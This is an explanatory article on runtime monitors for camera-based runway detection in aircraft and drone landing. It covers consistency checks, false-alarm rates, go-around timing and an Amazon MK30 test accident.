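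If the network misplaces one near corner so that the near end measures 36 pixels, that end gives a distance of 2,500 metres, while the far end still gives 3,000. σ determines whether this 500-metre disagreement is worrying. With typical width errors of a quarter of a pixel, the two estimates normally differ by about 100 metres, so a 500-metre difference is suspicious. With errors of one pixel, they normally differ by about 400 metres, so a 500-metre difference is little evidence of a mistake.

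The check therefore needs well-calibrated uncertainties, which Valentin and colleagues trained their network to produce. The monitor raises too many false alarms if the network underestimates its errors, and misses real mistakes if the network overestimates them.

Engineers can choose the false-alarm rate in advance if the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the sizes the network estimates. When there are two more measured numbers than unknowns, the chance that a sound set of points scores above a threshold c is e^(−c/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm on 1% of images, and 13.8 gives one on 0.1%. Raising the threshold also lets more bad results through. The formula can't predict how many, because that depends on the kinds of mistakes the network makes.

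### When all the points are wrong together

A consistency check can detect only mistakes that make the points disagree. Suppose the network marks the corners of a taxiway that is the same length as the runway beside it but only 23 metres wide. If the software assumes a width of 45 metres, it calculates a distance of about 5,900 metres to the near end and about 8,700 to the far end, so the check catches the error. If the network instead marks a parallel runway of the same size, all the points agree and the score is low, even though the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

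Satellite navigation has the same weakness. A receiver can reject one faulty signal that disagrees with the others, but an attacker can get past this check by transmitting a complete set of false signals that agree with each other.

The comparison with satellites also makes the camera check look stronger than it is. Satellites are separate machines, so one often fails while the others work, but a single network marks all the runway points from one photograph, and glare or a bent camera mount can shift every point at once. Such errors violate the formula's assumption of independence. The check is still a useful addition because it needs no second network or list of bad weather, but detecting the wrong runway requires outside information, such as a compass, a satellite position or a radio beacon.

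*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the 2026 study of camera-guided landing, compares monitors by what they examine. One kind checks that the aircraft is within its operational design domain, for example that visibility is good enough. Another checks whether the camera image is out-of-distribution. A third, which includes consistency checks on runway points, looks for abnormal behaviour in the network's internal signals or output.

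The three monitors can give different results for the same landing approach. In clear weather at a familiar airport, a network might place one corner of the runway on a patch of fresh tarmac. Nothing would trigger the first monitor, and the second may accept the picture as ordinary, but a consistency check could catch the misplaced corner. At an airport with unusual markings, the second monitor might reject a picture even though the network placed every corner correctly. In thick fog, the first could raise an alarm before the network has produced any answer to check.

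Using all three catches more errors but also adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejected 2% of good images, independently of the others, together they would reject about 5.9%. A fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate equal, because a monitor could catch every error simply by rejecting every image.

### Why an aircraft can't just stop

An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its pilot can't stop while the software processes another image. The usual fallback during landing is a *go-around*, in which the aircraft climbs away and makes another approach. This works only if the alarm comes early enough and the aircraft can climb safely without the camera's guidance.

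A typical airliner approaches at about 140 knots (72 metres per second) on a three-degree slope, so it descends at nearly 3.8 metres per second. From 60 metres up, it reaches the runway in about 16 seconds. If an alarm takes two seconds, the aircraft descends 7.5 metres in that time, and it sinks further while its engines build up power.

False alarms also add up. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 1,200 during a two-minute approach. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture and independent errors, about 70% of approaches would have at least one false alarm. Each go-around uses fuel and puts the aircraft back into traffic, and an aircraft low on fuel can't keep going around.

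Engineers can require alarms on three pictures in a row before the aircraft climbs away. If false alarms were independent, this would cut false go-arounds to about one approach in 800,000. The real improvement would be much smaller, because one misleading shadow can affect all three pictures.

A drone with vertical-lift propellers has more options because it can hover. But hovering drains the battery, and a drone that wrongly registers a landing may switch off the motors that keep it up. Landing at once is safe only if the ground below is clear. For its safe contingent landing, the MK30 switches to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear spot. If the drone is landing because that system failed, it depends on the failed system to find the spot.

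Amazon tests this fallback under difficult conditions. In February 2025, employees at Pendleton put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30, so that it had obstacles above and below. The MK30 sustained substantial damage, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the accident as a collision with terrain or an object. It is better to find such a problem on a test range than in a customer's backyard, where the obstacle below could be a person.
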